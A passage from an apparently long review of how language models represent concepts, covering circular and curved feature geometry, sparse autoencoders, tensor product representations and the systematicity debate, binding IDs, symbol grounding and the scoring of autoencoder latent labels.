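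Gupta and colleagues then looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days on the circle. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as phrases like "notably dusty" did, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps either. With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle.

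In ordinary web text, activations for a given day of the week were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, seven clusters remained.

The clusters and the lack of any effect on the predicted hour seem to be stronger evidence of discreteness than the stepwise output, because the names of the days are discrete tokens and the scores for those tokens explain much, but not all, of the stepwise pattern. Discreteness is also easy to find in weekdays, so the result may not carry over to colour or temperature.

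### Line lengths and magnitudes

The number of characters in a line can take many more values than the day of the week. In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict line breaks from tokens alone, without an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's example, a line has 42 characters so far and a limit of 50, so the next word can be "tin" but not "aluminum".

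A linear probe after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count, so the count easily satisfies the measurement version of the linear representation hypothesis. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The probe uses only one direction along which the count steadily increases, so it does not capture the rest of the curve's shape. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise, since a single line would make neighbouring counts hard to distinguish and a separate dimension for each count would be wasteful.

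The model uses this curve in its computation. Replacing the average vector for a count of 42 with that of another count, within those six dimensions, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Attention heads detect that the end of a line is near by rotating the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a particular offset, with a similar curve for the line width.

Circles, helices and twisting curves all fit within a few dimensions. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of counterexample in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector. These networks encoded positions in a sequence by magnitude rather than direction, in layers like those of an onion.

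A simplified version with digits shows why this is harder to accommodate. Suppose a network stores 3 followed by 7 as 3 + 0.7 = 3.7. Both digits lie on the same line at different scales, so no direction isolates either one. The first digit has to be read by rounding 3.7 down to 3, and the second by subtracting that 3, which leaves 0.7.

| Feature | Is it a single direction? | Does it have its own linear subspace? |
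|---|---|---|
| Day of the week, as one variable | No | Yes, a plane |
| Numbers in addition | No | Yes, up to nine dimensions |
| Characters in a line | No | Yes, about six dimensions |
| Items stored by magnitude | No | No, several items share one |

Any one row refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, but only the last is also a counterexample to the revised hypothesis of Engels and colleagues. That example comes from networks much simpler than language models.

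### Categories and lattices

Some concepts contain others, as "animal" contains "mammal". Park and colleagues extended their account to such hierarchies in 2025. They represented a category as a region, and the difference between a subcategory's vector and its parent's vector as perpendicular to the parent's vector. For example, if the vector for "animal" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 1), the difference is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 0). They found this pattern in the last layer of a language model.

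Right angles are weak evidence by themselves, because random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular. According to Lee and colleagues, Golechha and Nandi (2024) made this point about random concepts, which weakens the earlier claim about causally separable ones. Park and colleagues replied by comparing true parents with random vectors. For a true parent a and child m, (m − a)·a is close to zero, which implies that the child's vector contains the parent's. For a random vector r, m·r is close to zero, so (m − r)·r is close to −‖r‖². The comparison with random vectors therefore adds almost nothing, because it shows little more than that r has nonzero length.

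Xiong defines categories by their attributes instead. An object with vector v has attribute m if v·dₘ ≥ τₘ, where dₘ is the attribute's direction and τₘ is a threshold. Each attribute divides the space in two, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Birds might be the objects that fly, have feathers and lay eggs, and adding "can hunt" gives a smaller region for eagles. These concepts form a lattice when ordered by inclusion, meaning that any two have a largest common subconcept (their meet) and a smallest common superconcept (their join).

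Xiong proves that such a lattice always exists, but any table of objects and attributes produces one, even a table computed from random vectors. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a model's directions produce the right table. Xiong reports supporting results for five domains from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. The attributes came from GPT-4o, so the test partly measures agreement between language models.

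Xiong's formula for the meet of two concepts also looks doubtful. It takes the lower of the two concepts' values for each attribute. The meet of "bird" and "predator" should have feathers and hunt, but this formula would make both attributes weak.

### What a dictionary does to a curve

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a circle, and its sparsity penalty determines which latents it uses to do so. Because latents can't be negative, two of them can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, so a circle around the origin needs at least three. Three directions 120 degrees apart reconstruct all seven weekdays exactly, with an average penalty of 1.64 for a circle of radius 1. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, reduce the penalty to 1. Training therefore favours a separate latent for each day, and the activity of these latents no longer shows that Monday is closer to Tuesday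 than to Friday.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve. In *shattering*, different latents cover separate pieces, as in the weekday example. In *dilution*, many redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the curve. On synthetic data with known shapes, TopK SAEs came closest to capture with about four active latents and did worse with more or fewer.

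Bhalla and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on Llama 3.1 8B, and these mostly showed dilution, with many more latents needed to reconstruct a curve than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to a particular final digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The researchers suggest that this partly explains why SAE dictionaries are unstable, since there are many ways to cover the same curve with pieces.

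They also tried to put the pieces back together. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. They fit a model from physics, the Ising model, in which

log p(s) = Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ bᵢsᵢ + constant

The term bᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents tend to be active together or separately once the others are taken into account. J is positive for latents that span a curve together and negative for latents that divide it up, so large values of either sign identify a group. Grouping latents by J recovered known curves for temperature and colour and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Grouping them by the similarity of their decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked less well, although that comparison covered only three concepts.

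The curve that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to the weekdays avoids the pieces, but fitting it requires knowing the seven values and their order in advance. It also interpolates between the days, so it includes points that Gupta and colleagues could not find in ordinary text. Bhalla and colleagues call their own grouping "a workaround, not a solution" until someone builds a dictionary whose basic units are curves and surfaces.

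### Seven symbols and a circle

In a rule base, the order of the week has to be written down:

```
next(monday, tuesday).
next(tuesday, wednesday).
next(wednesday, thursday).
next(thursday, friday).
next(friday, saturday).
next(saturday, sunday).
next(sunday, monday).

after(D, 0, D).
after(D, N, E) :- N > 0, next(D, C), M is N - 1, after(C, M, E).
```

The last rule counts N days forward one step at a time. Without the seven facts, `monday` is no closer to `tuesday` than to `friday`. Swapping the names `tuesday` and `friday` throughout the file would matter no more than renaming `mother` did.

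When the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, days one, two and three steps apart are separated by distances of 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95. The representation therefore includes the order of the days and the distances between them, and swapping the vectors for Tuesday and Friday would destroy both. A single rotation by 51.4 degrees can replace the seven facts about `next` that a symbolic system would store.

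However, the distances between days don't determine which way the week runs. Sunday and Tuesday are equally far from Monday, so a network still needs weights that rotate the circle in the right direction or, as in Llama 3.1 8B, convert the day to a number and add.

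## Binding and composition: whether learned vectors do the work of symbols

In the rule base for Colin's family, `mother(penelope, victoria)` and `mother(victoria, penelope)` contain the same three symbols but state different facts, because the order of the names shows who is the mother. A vector for either fact has to bind each person to a role, as well as encode that Penelope, Victoria and motherhood are involved. Since the 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists have disagreed about whether neural networks can do this, and about whether a network that does it is a symbol system after all.

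### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) put the classical case in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their target was connectionism, the programme of explaining human thought by networks of simple units. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have constituents (John, Mary, loving) that can occur in different positions, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement of these constituents.
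3. A network either has representations and processes of this kind or it doesn't.
4. If it doesn't, it can't explain why thought is systematic.
5. If it does, it is one way of building a symbol system, as a silicon chip is, and adds nothing to psychology.

Connectionism is therefore either a false theory of the mind or a theory of how brains implement symbols.

Someone who had memorised a phrase book could know the sentence "John loves Mary" without knowing "Mary loves John". A fluent speaker who understands one also understands the other, and Fodor and Pylyshyn think that anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. To illustrate the fourth premise, they describe a network with one node for A, one for B and one for "A and B", wired so that the third node activates the other two. The network gets from "A and B" to A, as a logician would, but the node for "A and B" doesn't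 contain the node for A. Only the label we give it contains "A". The network could just as easily be wired to get from "A and B" to A but not to B.

The first two premises can be challenged. People solve the same logical problem more easily with some subject matter than with others, so human reasoning isn't perfectly systematic. Aizawa also argued in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003) that constituents don't guarantee systematicity. A programmer could write a grammar that accepts `loves(john, mary)` and rejects `loves(mary, john)`. The classical explanation therefore also needs general rules for combining constituents, and some reason why minds have those rules.

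### From sums to tensor products

Most of the methods in earlier sections treat an activation as a sum of feature directions, and a plain sum can't record order. Suppose a network represents 2 as (1, 0), 1 as (0, 1) and 7 as (1, 1). If it encodes a sequence by adding its digits' vectors, both 2, 1, 7 and 7, 1, 2 become (2, 2). The network couldn't reverse the sequence using only this vector.

Adding a position vector to each digit's vector doesn't preserve the order of the digits, because the sum of (2 + first), (1 + second) and (7 + third) is the same whichever digit goes with which position. Each digit has to interact with its position before the network adds everything up, and multiplication is the simplest way to do that.

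Smolensky's tensor product representations, which he developed in the late 1980s, do this for any structure that consists of fillers (here, digits) in roles (here, positions). The product f ⊗ r is a table of numbers, with the i-th coordinate of f times the j-th coordinate of r in row i and column j. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

M = Σ fₖ ⊗ rₖ

Let the three positions be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each product then puts its digit into a column of its own, and the two sequences have different matrices:

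```
2, 1, 7:   1 0 1        7, 1, 2:   1 0 1
           0 1 1                   1 1 0
```

Multiplying a matrix by a position vector recovers the digit in that position, an operation Smolensky calls unbinding. For the third position, the first matrix gives (1, 1), the vector for 7, and the second gives (1, 0), the vector for 2.

The position vectors don't have to be at right angles. Take two positions, r₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and r₂ = (1, 0.5). The matrix for the sequence 2, 1 is then

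```
0.6  0.8
1    0.5
```

and multiplying it by r₁ gives (1, 1), which would be a 7 that isn't in the sequence. The correct result requires a separate unbinding vector u₁ whose dot product is 1 with r₁ and 0 with r₂. Here u₁ = (−1, 2), and multiplying the matrix by it gives (1, 0), the vector for 2. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

A network has no need to lay out its numbers in a table. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore look for activations of the form

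h = W · vec(M) + b

where vec(M) is the matrix written out as one long list, and W and b are a fixed matrix and vector. W can mix the entries so thoroughly that no coordinate of h means anything on its own, but unbinding still works if the network can undo W.

One could avoid tensor products by treating "2 in first position" as a separate feature. With 20 digits and six positions, that takes 120 unrelated directions, whereas a tensor product representation builds the same 120 pairs from 26 vectors. It also uses the same vector for 2 in first position and 2 in third position, which makes 2 a reusable constituent in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

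### Smolensky's reply and the objections to it

Smolensky accepts that thoughts have constituents, but denies that a network with constituents merely implements a symbol system. On his account, the constituents are vectors, and the exact laws of thought concern the numbers in them. Symbolic rules approximate the results, as Newtonian mechanics approximates the behavior of objects that obey quantum mechanics. The theory of the vectors therefore adds to psychology by explaining when and how the symbolic rules fail.

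In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1990) objected that these are not real constituents. Whenever someone writes `loves(john, mary)`, the symbol `john` is physically there and can affect what an interpreter does. In the last matrix above, neither the vector for 2 nor the vector for 1 appears in any row or column. They concluded that only the numbers present can cause anything, so the supposed constituents can't explain systematic behaviour.

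Under a weaker definition of causal relevance, the filler for 2 is relevant to the network's behaviour if replacing it with the filler for 7 reliably makes the network behave as if its input had contained a 7. A filler can meet this definition even if it is spread over the whole vector. Researchers can test for this by intervening on trained networks.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that nothing requires a network to use tensor products. Smolensky had shown how to design a systematic network, but they argued that a connectionist could equally well design an unsystematic one. Researchers can now check which kind training produces.

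### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, began with small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six tokens. The encoder compresses the sequence into one vector, and the decoder produces the answer from it, so any record of order must be in that vector. They fitted the formula above to the encoder's vectors by adjusting W, b and the filler and role vectors, then gave the decoder the formula's output in place of the real vector. On average, the decoder still produced the whole sequence correctly 99.97% of the time.

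They repeated the fit on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For three embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector, the formula explained 90% to 94% of the variance (R²). For the last-layer activation at the full stop in the language models Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, it explained 64% to 74%.

These fits are weaker evidence for reusable constituents than they seem. In the digit experiments, the filler and role vectors had 64 dimensions each, far more than the number of fillers or roles. All their products can then be linearly independent, which lets W map each one to any vector. The formula would therefore fit any network that adds up one contribution per digit and position, even if the contributions for "2 in first position" and "2 in third position" had nothing in common. The fits do show that the contributions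 add up, which is a real finding but not enough to establish composition.

The better test is to leave some combinations out of the fitting. Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula again, withholding one digit for each position, then used it to predict vectors for sequences with the missing pairs. The decoders' accuracy on the predicted vectors averaged 94%, ranging from 100% for the simplest recurrent networks to 82% for one of the more complex kinds on copying. They also kept seven nouns out of subject position and seven others out of object position. For the embedding models, the average R² was 0.95 on sentences with the missing pairs, compared with 0.97 on ordinary test sentences. The digit result is more informative, because the decoder had to get the whole sequence right, whereas most of each test sentence was made up of combinations already used in the fitting.

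Another test concerns behaviour. Given "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a language model should continue with "actor". Instead of taking the activation to patch in from a prompt with "linguist" as the subject, Zhang and McCoy calculated the change that a new subject should make,

W · vec((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

and used it to construct the patched activation without a second run. Across layers and positions, the effects of the constructed patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models. The models' answers thus depend on what the formula captures. But simply subtracting the average activation for "actor" from the average for "linguist" would probably work about as well, so this result also leaves open whether the models build subjects and objects from the same parts.

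Unbinding is a linear operation, so the fitted formula also provides linear probes without further training. In one network that reversed sequences, an ordinary probe identified the first digit only 59% of the time, although the decoder always recovered it. The probe calculated from the formula was right 57% of the time. Such similar failure rates would be hard to explain unless the formula had captured much of the vector's geometry.

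Zhang and McCoy supplied the roles themselves, and all their sentences had the same form. The subject was always the second word, so the experiment can't distinguish a role for subjects from a role for second words.

McCoy and colleagues compared several sets of roles on more varied material. In small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved letters, positions counted from both ends gave a good fit for every architecture. A scheme that identified each letter by its neighbours fit worse despite having 729 roles instead of 21, so a good fit doesn't depend only on the number of adjustable parameters. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, the plain sum worked well.

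They also analysed seven language models. They trained decoders to reconstruct sentences of varying structure, including passives, from the activation at the full stop, then replaced that activation with the formula's output. The formula worked much better with positions counted from both ends of the sentence than with grammatical roles. This matters for the systematicity argument because "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet was helped by the spy" express a thought with the same constituents and relations but put the words in different positions, and these activations seem to encode mainly the positions.

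McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20B's activations for the varying parts of the input, at every layer, during tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They report that the model's behaviour stayed largely the same. They also edited its activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that it responded as if the lawyer were the clever one.

### Binding by shared labels

A transformer keeps a separate vector at each position, so it could also bind two items by marking both with the same label. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found labels of this kind, which they call binding IDs. Their main example is "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", followed by a question about which city Alice or Bob lives in.

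On their account, the activations at the two countries are approximately

France: f(France) + b(0)

Thailand: f(Thailand) + b(1)

and the activations at the two names carry corresponding vectors. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his. Adding a position vector failed in the digit example because everything ended up in one total. Here it works because France and Thailand stay in separate activations.

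Feng and Steinhardt estimated b(1) − b(0) by averaging over many pairs of contexts. They then swapped the labels by adding this difference to one country's activation and subtracting it from the other's. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B gave the answer that the original text supports.

| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
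| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and people | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The last row is the strongest evidence that these vectors work as matching labels, because applying both edits restores the right answer, although either one alone destroys it.

The labels are also partly independent of the subject matter. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own labels, and guessing would give 33%. It was 80% with labels from a task about fruit, 71% with labels from one about coloured shapes and 47% with labels from one about biographies.

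Binding IDs resemble arbitrary names like `r17`, which also serve only to show that two things belong together. But `r17` either matches another symbol or doesn't, while binding IDs lie in a continuous space. Points between and beyond the IDs a model normally uses can also work as IDs, and the model confuses IDs that are close together.

Later work suggests that models bind items in more than one way. Feng and Steinhardt had already found one question-answering task in which the model uses a different method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) covers ten tasks and nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It reports that looking up a pair by the order in which it was introduced works for the first and last pairs but becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list. The models compensate with two other mechanisms, a lexical one that finds the answer through the word bound to it and a reflexive one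 that points directly to the answer. A rule-base interpreter, by contrast, retrieves the fifth of ten facts as reliably as the first.

### Variables for arbitrary words

Binding a name to a country still involves particular words, whereas the variables in a rule such as `grandparent(A,B)` can stand for anything. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such variables in Llama3-70B, using a task that psychologists had used to argue that people process symbols. The model reads two examples of a pattern, such as "cup lamp cup" and "road fish road", and must then complete "tree sock" with "tree". The words are random, so associations between them don't help. The model gets 95% of these problems right.

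Yang and colleagues attribute this to three kinds of attention head:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads* in early layers compare the words within an example. At the second "cup", such a head finds the earlier "cup" and passes on its place in the example instead of its identity. The result works like the variable A.
2. *Symbolic induction heads* in middle layers use the sequence of variables in the examples to predict the next variable, which is A again.
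3. *Retrieval heads* in later layers find the word that A stands for in the current problem, "tree".

To find the first kind of head, they paired prompts such as "cup lamp cup" and "lamp cup cup", which end in the same word but give it a different role in the pattern. When they copied the outputs of certain early heads at that word from one prompt to the other, the model's prediction shifted towards the pattern of the prompt the outputs came from. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had little effect until almost none were left. The causal tests used only 20 prompts at a time, but attention patterns measured on over a thousand prompts also fit this account.

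The variables are not completely abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head still carry some information about the particular words, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the model carries out the three steps only approximately. They suggest this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task to find out when variables appear. They swapped the average activation for one pattern with the average for the other and measured how often the model then followed the other pattern. When models first reached 95% accuracy, this "flip rate" was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% for 100 words, and close to 100% for 500 or more. With 100 words but ten patterns instead of two, it was 95%.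 A small vocabulary evidently lets the model succeed by learning about particular words.

The difference affects behaviour. In another experiment, Li and Webb trained models on sequences in which each word always filled the same role, either A or B. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words did well on new sequences of this kind but failed when the roles were reversed. Models with larger vocabularies passed the test with reversed roles.

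Architecture made little difference. Even a network without attention reached a flip rate of 100%, though it is unclear how. Li and Webb's small models reproduced only the first of the three kinds of attention head found in Llama3-70B.

Fodor and McLaughlin were therefore right that a network's architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity, since the same architecture can learn either solution. But these results also undermine the idea that only the architecture could explain systematicity. If varied experience is enough to make a network systematic, it might be part of why people are.

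There is less direct evidence about how systematic large models are in general. GPT-OSS-20B solved over 96% of the problems on four of McCoy and colleagues' six tasks, but only 76% of the syllogisms, such as inferring from "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters" that no gamblers are polite agents. A short logic program would solve them all. None of these experiments includes the largest commercial models, and better answers from those models wouldn't by themselves show that the models use variables.

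### The language of thought

The modern defence of the classical view focuses more on how people and animals think than on what networks can't do. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) argue from experiments that much of thought takes place in an internal language. They characterise this language by six properties that tend to occur together: discrete constituents, roles that are independent of their fillers, predicates with arguments, logical operators, usefulness for many kinds of inference, and abstract content. They find this cluster in how people track objects they see, in how infants and animals reason, and in unconscious inference. They allow that some mental representations may be more like pictures.

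One argument for a language of thought is that it is the best available explanation of human thinking, so a good rival explanation would weaken the case. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now provide one. People's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly used to count as strong evidence that minds contain symbols. If networks without built-in symbols have similar abilities, that evidence is weaker.

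A defender of symbols can reply that language models learn from text written by people. If people think in symbols, the text will have symbolic structure, and a model that predicts it well may acquire that structure. The networks' success would then not show that symbols are unnecessary. The mechanisms inside the networks also complicate the critics' case. Yang and colleagues regard their results as evidence against the claim that symbol processing must be innate, but in favour of the older claim that abstract reasoning requires some kind of symbol processing.

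The dispute is then about how closely a mechanism has to match the six properties. Binding IDs provide something like predicates with arguments, and they partly transfer between tasks, which suggests that they are useful for more than one kind of inference. It is more doubtful that roles are independent of fillers, because a variable that retains traces of "cup" is not fully independent of what fills it. But human reasoning is also sensitive to content, so this imperfection doesn't make language models less like people.

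### Implementing symbols and approximating them

A laptop implements a symbol system although its voltages vary continuously. Slightly different voltages all count as 1, and the differences between them don't affect the next step. A network implements a symbol system in the same sense if one can map its activations to symbolic expressions so that each step of the network matches a step of a symbolic program, and differences between activations for the same expression don't affect the next step. If those differences sometimes make the network's result differ from the program's, the network only approximates the symbol system.

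One can test this by dividing an activation into the part that a symbolic formula predicts and a remainder:

h = ĥ + e

If the network implements the symbols, replacing e with the remainder from a different input should never change the answer. R² measures the size of e but not its effect on the answer, so the values of 0.64 to 0.74 for language models don't show whether they implement the symbols. McCoy and colleagues found that their decoders often reconstructed complex sentences more accurately from ĥ than from the model's own activation. They infer that the model has a symbolic structure but implements it imperfectly, with e acting as noise. However, they trained those decoders themselves, so the result doesn't show how e affects the language model's own output.

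Renaming provides another test. The rule base worked the same after `mother` became `r17`. Likewise, a network that implements the pattern in "cup lamp cup" should do equally well with any words it can tell apart, and its mistakes shouldn't depend on the words used. The word-specific traces in Llama3-70B, the confusion between nearby binding IDs and the weakness in the middle of long lists all suggest that the models studied so far approximate symbolic processing rather than implement it. A classical theorist could call them faults in the hardware, but Smolensky's account is the better explanation if it can predict from the vectors which mistakes will occur.

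Long chains of reasoning should make the difference easier to see. Each logic gate in a laptop restores its output to a clean 0 or 1, so small errors don't build up. If a network retrieved a filler correctly 98% of the time and didn't correct its errors, it would complete 20 successive retrievals without error only 67% of the time. A system with limited memory would also fail on long chains, as people do, but its failures should depend on the length of the chain and not on how similar the fillers' vectors are.

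## Meaning, identity and editing in the two kinds of system

In Cyc, a knowledge base that people have been writing by hand since 1984, the fact that Paris is the capital of France takes one line:

```
(#$capitalCity #$France #$Paris)
```

A symbolic system using the notation from the example of Colin's family would store the fact that Paris is the capital of France as `capital(france, paris)`. A language model's weights make "Paris" a likely continuation of "The capital of France is" without containing any such line, and the same weights help predict a great deal of other text.

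| | Knowledge base | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What an item stands for | The designer stipulates it | Researchers infer it from what activates a direction and what the direction changes |
| When two items are the same | They are the same symbol or they aren't | Two directions are similar to some degree |
| How to move the capital to Lyon | Replace one fact | Change weights that also process other inputs |
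| What changes as a result | Whatever the rules connect to that fact | Some related answers and perhaps some unrelated ones |
| Where the knowledge comes from | People enter facts and rules | Training on text |

### What `paris` stands for

An interpreter compares `paris` only with other symbols, never with the city, so the file is about a city only because its author says so. Likewise, renaming `mother` as `r17` made no difference to the interpreter's conclusions about grandparents. SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd developed in 1968, could follow English instructions about simulated blocks, but "red" and "block" still meant whatever his code linked them to.

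Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, calls this kind of meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compares a symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone learning it as a second language might succeed, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, by drawing on a language they already know and their experience of the world. Someone learning a first language this way would go endlessly from one meaningless string to the next.

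Defenders of symbolic systems usually reply that the symbols only need to be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad thinks making that connection is most of the problem, because cognition consists largely of picking out the things that symbols refer to. In his proposal, a system first learns from perception which features distinguish horses from everything else, and "horse" is the name of that learned category. The system can then combine such names to describe things it has never seen. He considers neural networks a natural candidate for learning the features.

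A language model trained only on text seems to face the same grounding problem as a symbolic system. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that, unlike a hand-designed symbol, the vector for "Paris" isn't arbitrary, since training places words with similar uses close together. But that only relates words to other words. Harnad asked for referential grounding, a connection between the internal state and the city itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models have it, especially after training on human ratings, because their states then have the right causal history with the world. They don't claim that these models understand anything, and they argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

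The argument from ratings seems to depend on how the raters judge answers. A rater who checks an atlas rewards "Paris" because Paris is the capital, but one who likes confident answers would reward a confident "Lyon" just as readily. People also connect both kinds of system to the city. For the symbolic system, it is the person who typed in the fact, and for the model, it is the many people who wrote the training text. If France moved its government, neither system would change until someone edited the file or retrained the model.

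### When an internal state represents something

Nobody specified which activations of a language model stand for Paris, so researchers need criteria for deciding. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four questions about an internal state: whether it carries information about something, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. For example, signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before a simple linear readout could identify the object. Many machine learning researchers call any hidden layer a representation of its input, which requires only that the layer carry information about the input. Baker and colleagues regard the stricter concepts as suited to other kinds of research, not as more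 correct.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something:

1. The state carries information about it.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to that thing, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour.

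A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the printer had. Someone who navigates with the map relies only on the information about the streets, so for that person it doesn't represent the ink. Someone who uses it to mop up milk relies on neither kind of information.

An accurate probe for a direction that supposedly represents Paris establishes only the first condition. The others require interventions. If a model is answering questions about a visitor to Paris, replacing the direction's contribution with the one for Rome should change the river in its answers from the Seine to the Tiber and leave the currency as the euro, across many wordings.

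These conditions still leave open what exactly a state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose the direction also responds to Paris, Texas. If a state represents whatever activates it, this one represents "Paris in France or Paris in Texas", and it can never be wrong. Measuring how much information a state carries doesn't reveal errors either. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing glasses that flip the image, who reaches the wrong way although their visual system carries as much information as before.

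One way to settle what an internal state represents, which the philosopher Nicholas Shea emphasises, is to look at the processes that use it. Suppose a direction in a model's activations responds to both Paris, France and Paris, Texas. If later layers respond to it by making "Seine" and "Louvre" more likely even when the text is about Texas, the direction represents the French city and its response to the Texan one is a mistake. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) likewise raises the question of whether the content of a vector in an AI model depends on the inputs that produce it or on the behaviour it produces.

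### How researchers score a label

Nobody can run such tests by hand on the hundreds of thousands of latents in a dictionary, so language models write the labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a label a hypothesis, either about what activates a latent or about what the latent does to the output. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical test of the first kind. One language model is given up to ten of the passages that activate a latent most strongly and five from each quarter of its range of activity, and writes a description. In the next step, called detection scoring, a second model reads the description along with up to 50 new passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't, and predicts which are which.

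The random passages make the test easy. Suppose a latent responds to Paris as the seat of the French government, and its label is "France". Few random passages mention France, so the second model would sort nearly all 100 correctly. If the 50 inactive passages were all about French cooking, it would accept them all, and its accuracy would fall to 50%. To find such passages, called hard negatives, the same paper collects up to 50 that activate a different latent with a similar decoder direction but don't activate the one being tested.

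McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, shows how often accurate labels fail to single out a latent. In a public collection of 722 latents from two language models, human experts used only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 latents, and 82.1% of latents shared their label with at least one other. A reader given a label would, on average, still have to choose among the equivalent of about seven latents. McCann proposes testing a label on passages that activate its latent but not a similar one, and on passages that activate the similar one but not its latent. A label that fits both latents equally well would score about 0.5.

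McCann expects machine-written labels to be duplicated at least as often. That may be right, but most of the common labels in the collection concern singular and plural forms, and a sample from one area of grammar will contain more duplicates than a whole dictionary. The experts also sometimes added notes, such as "algebra contexts", that distinguish latents with the same short label.

The tests can also contain shortcuts that make a high score possible without understanding the label. In fuzzing, another common test, the second model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks show where the latent is active. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines fuzzing data from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents and their labels. The active passages were 17 tokens long, with the strongest response always on the middle token, whereas the marks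 in the inactive passages almost never fell in the middle. A rule that checked only the middle token, without reading the label, scored higher than the language models whose results the site had stored. The language models rarely followed this cue in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer, so the shortcut alone doesn't explain their scores.

Some labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labelled "third-person singular verbs" that actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written to fit the label failed to activate it. *FADE* (2025) traces some failures to the text sample, which left out items such as line breaks, so no label based on it could mention them. Other latents are hard to label at all. *DECODE* (2026) includes a category for latents whose activating passages have no coherent pattern. It also notes that different language models often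 write contradictory descriptions of the same latent, and there is no official answer to show which is right.

### Inputs, outputs and weights

Two correct descriptions of one latent can also differ because one describes its inputs and the other its effects. For example, a latent might respond to "The capital of France is" and make "Paris" more likely. Someone looking at its inputs would call it a latent for questions about the French capital, and someone looking at its effects would call it a latent for the word "Paris".

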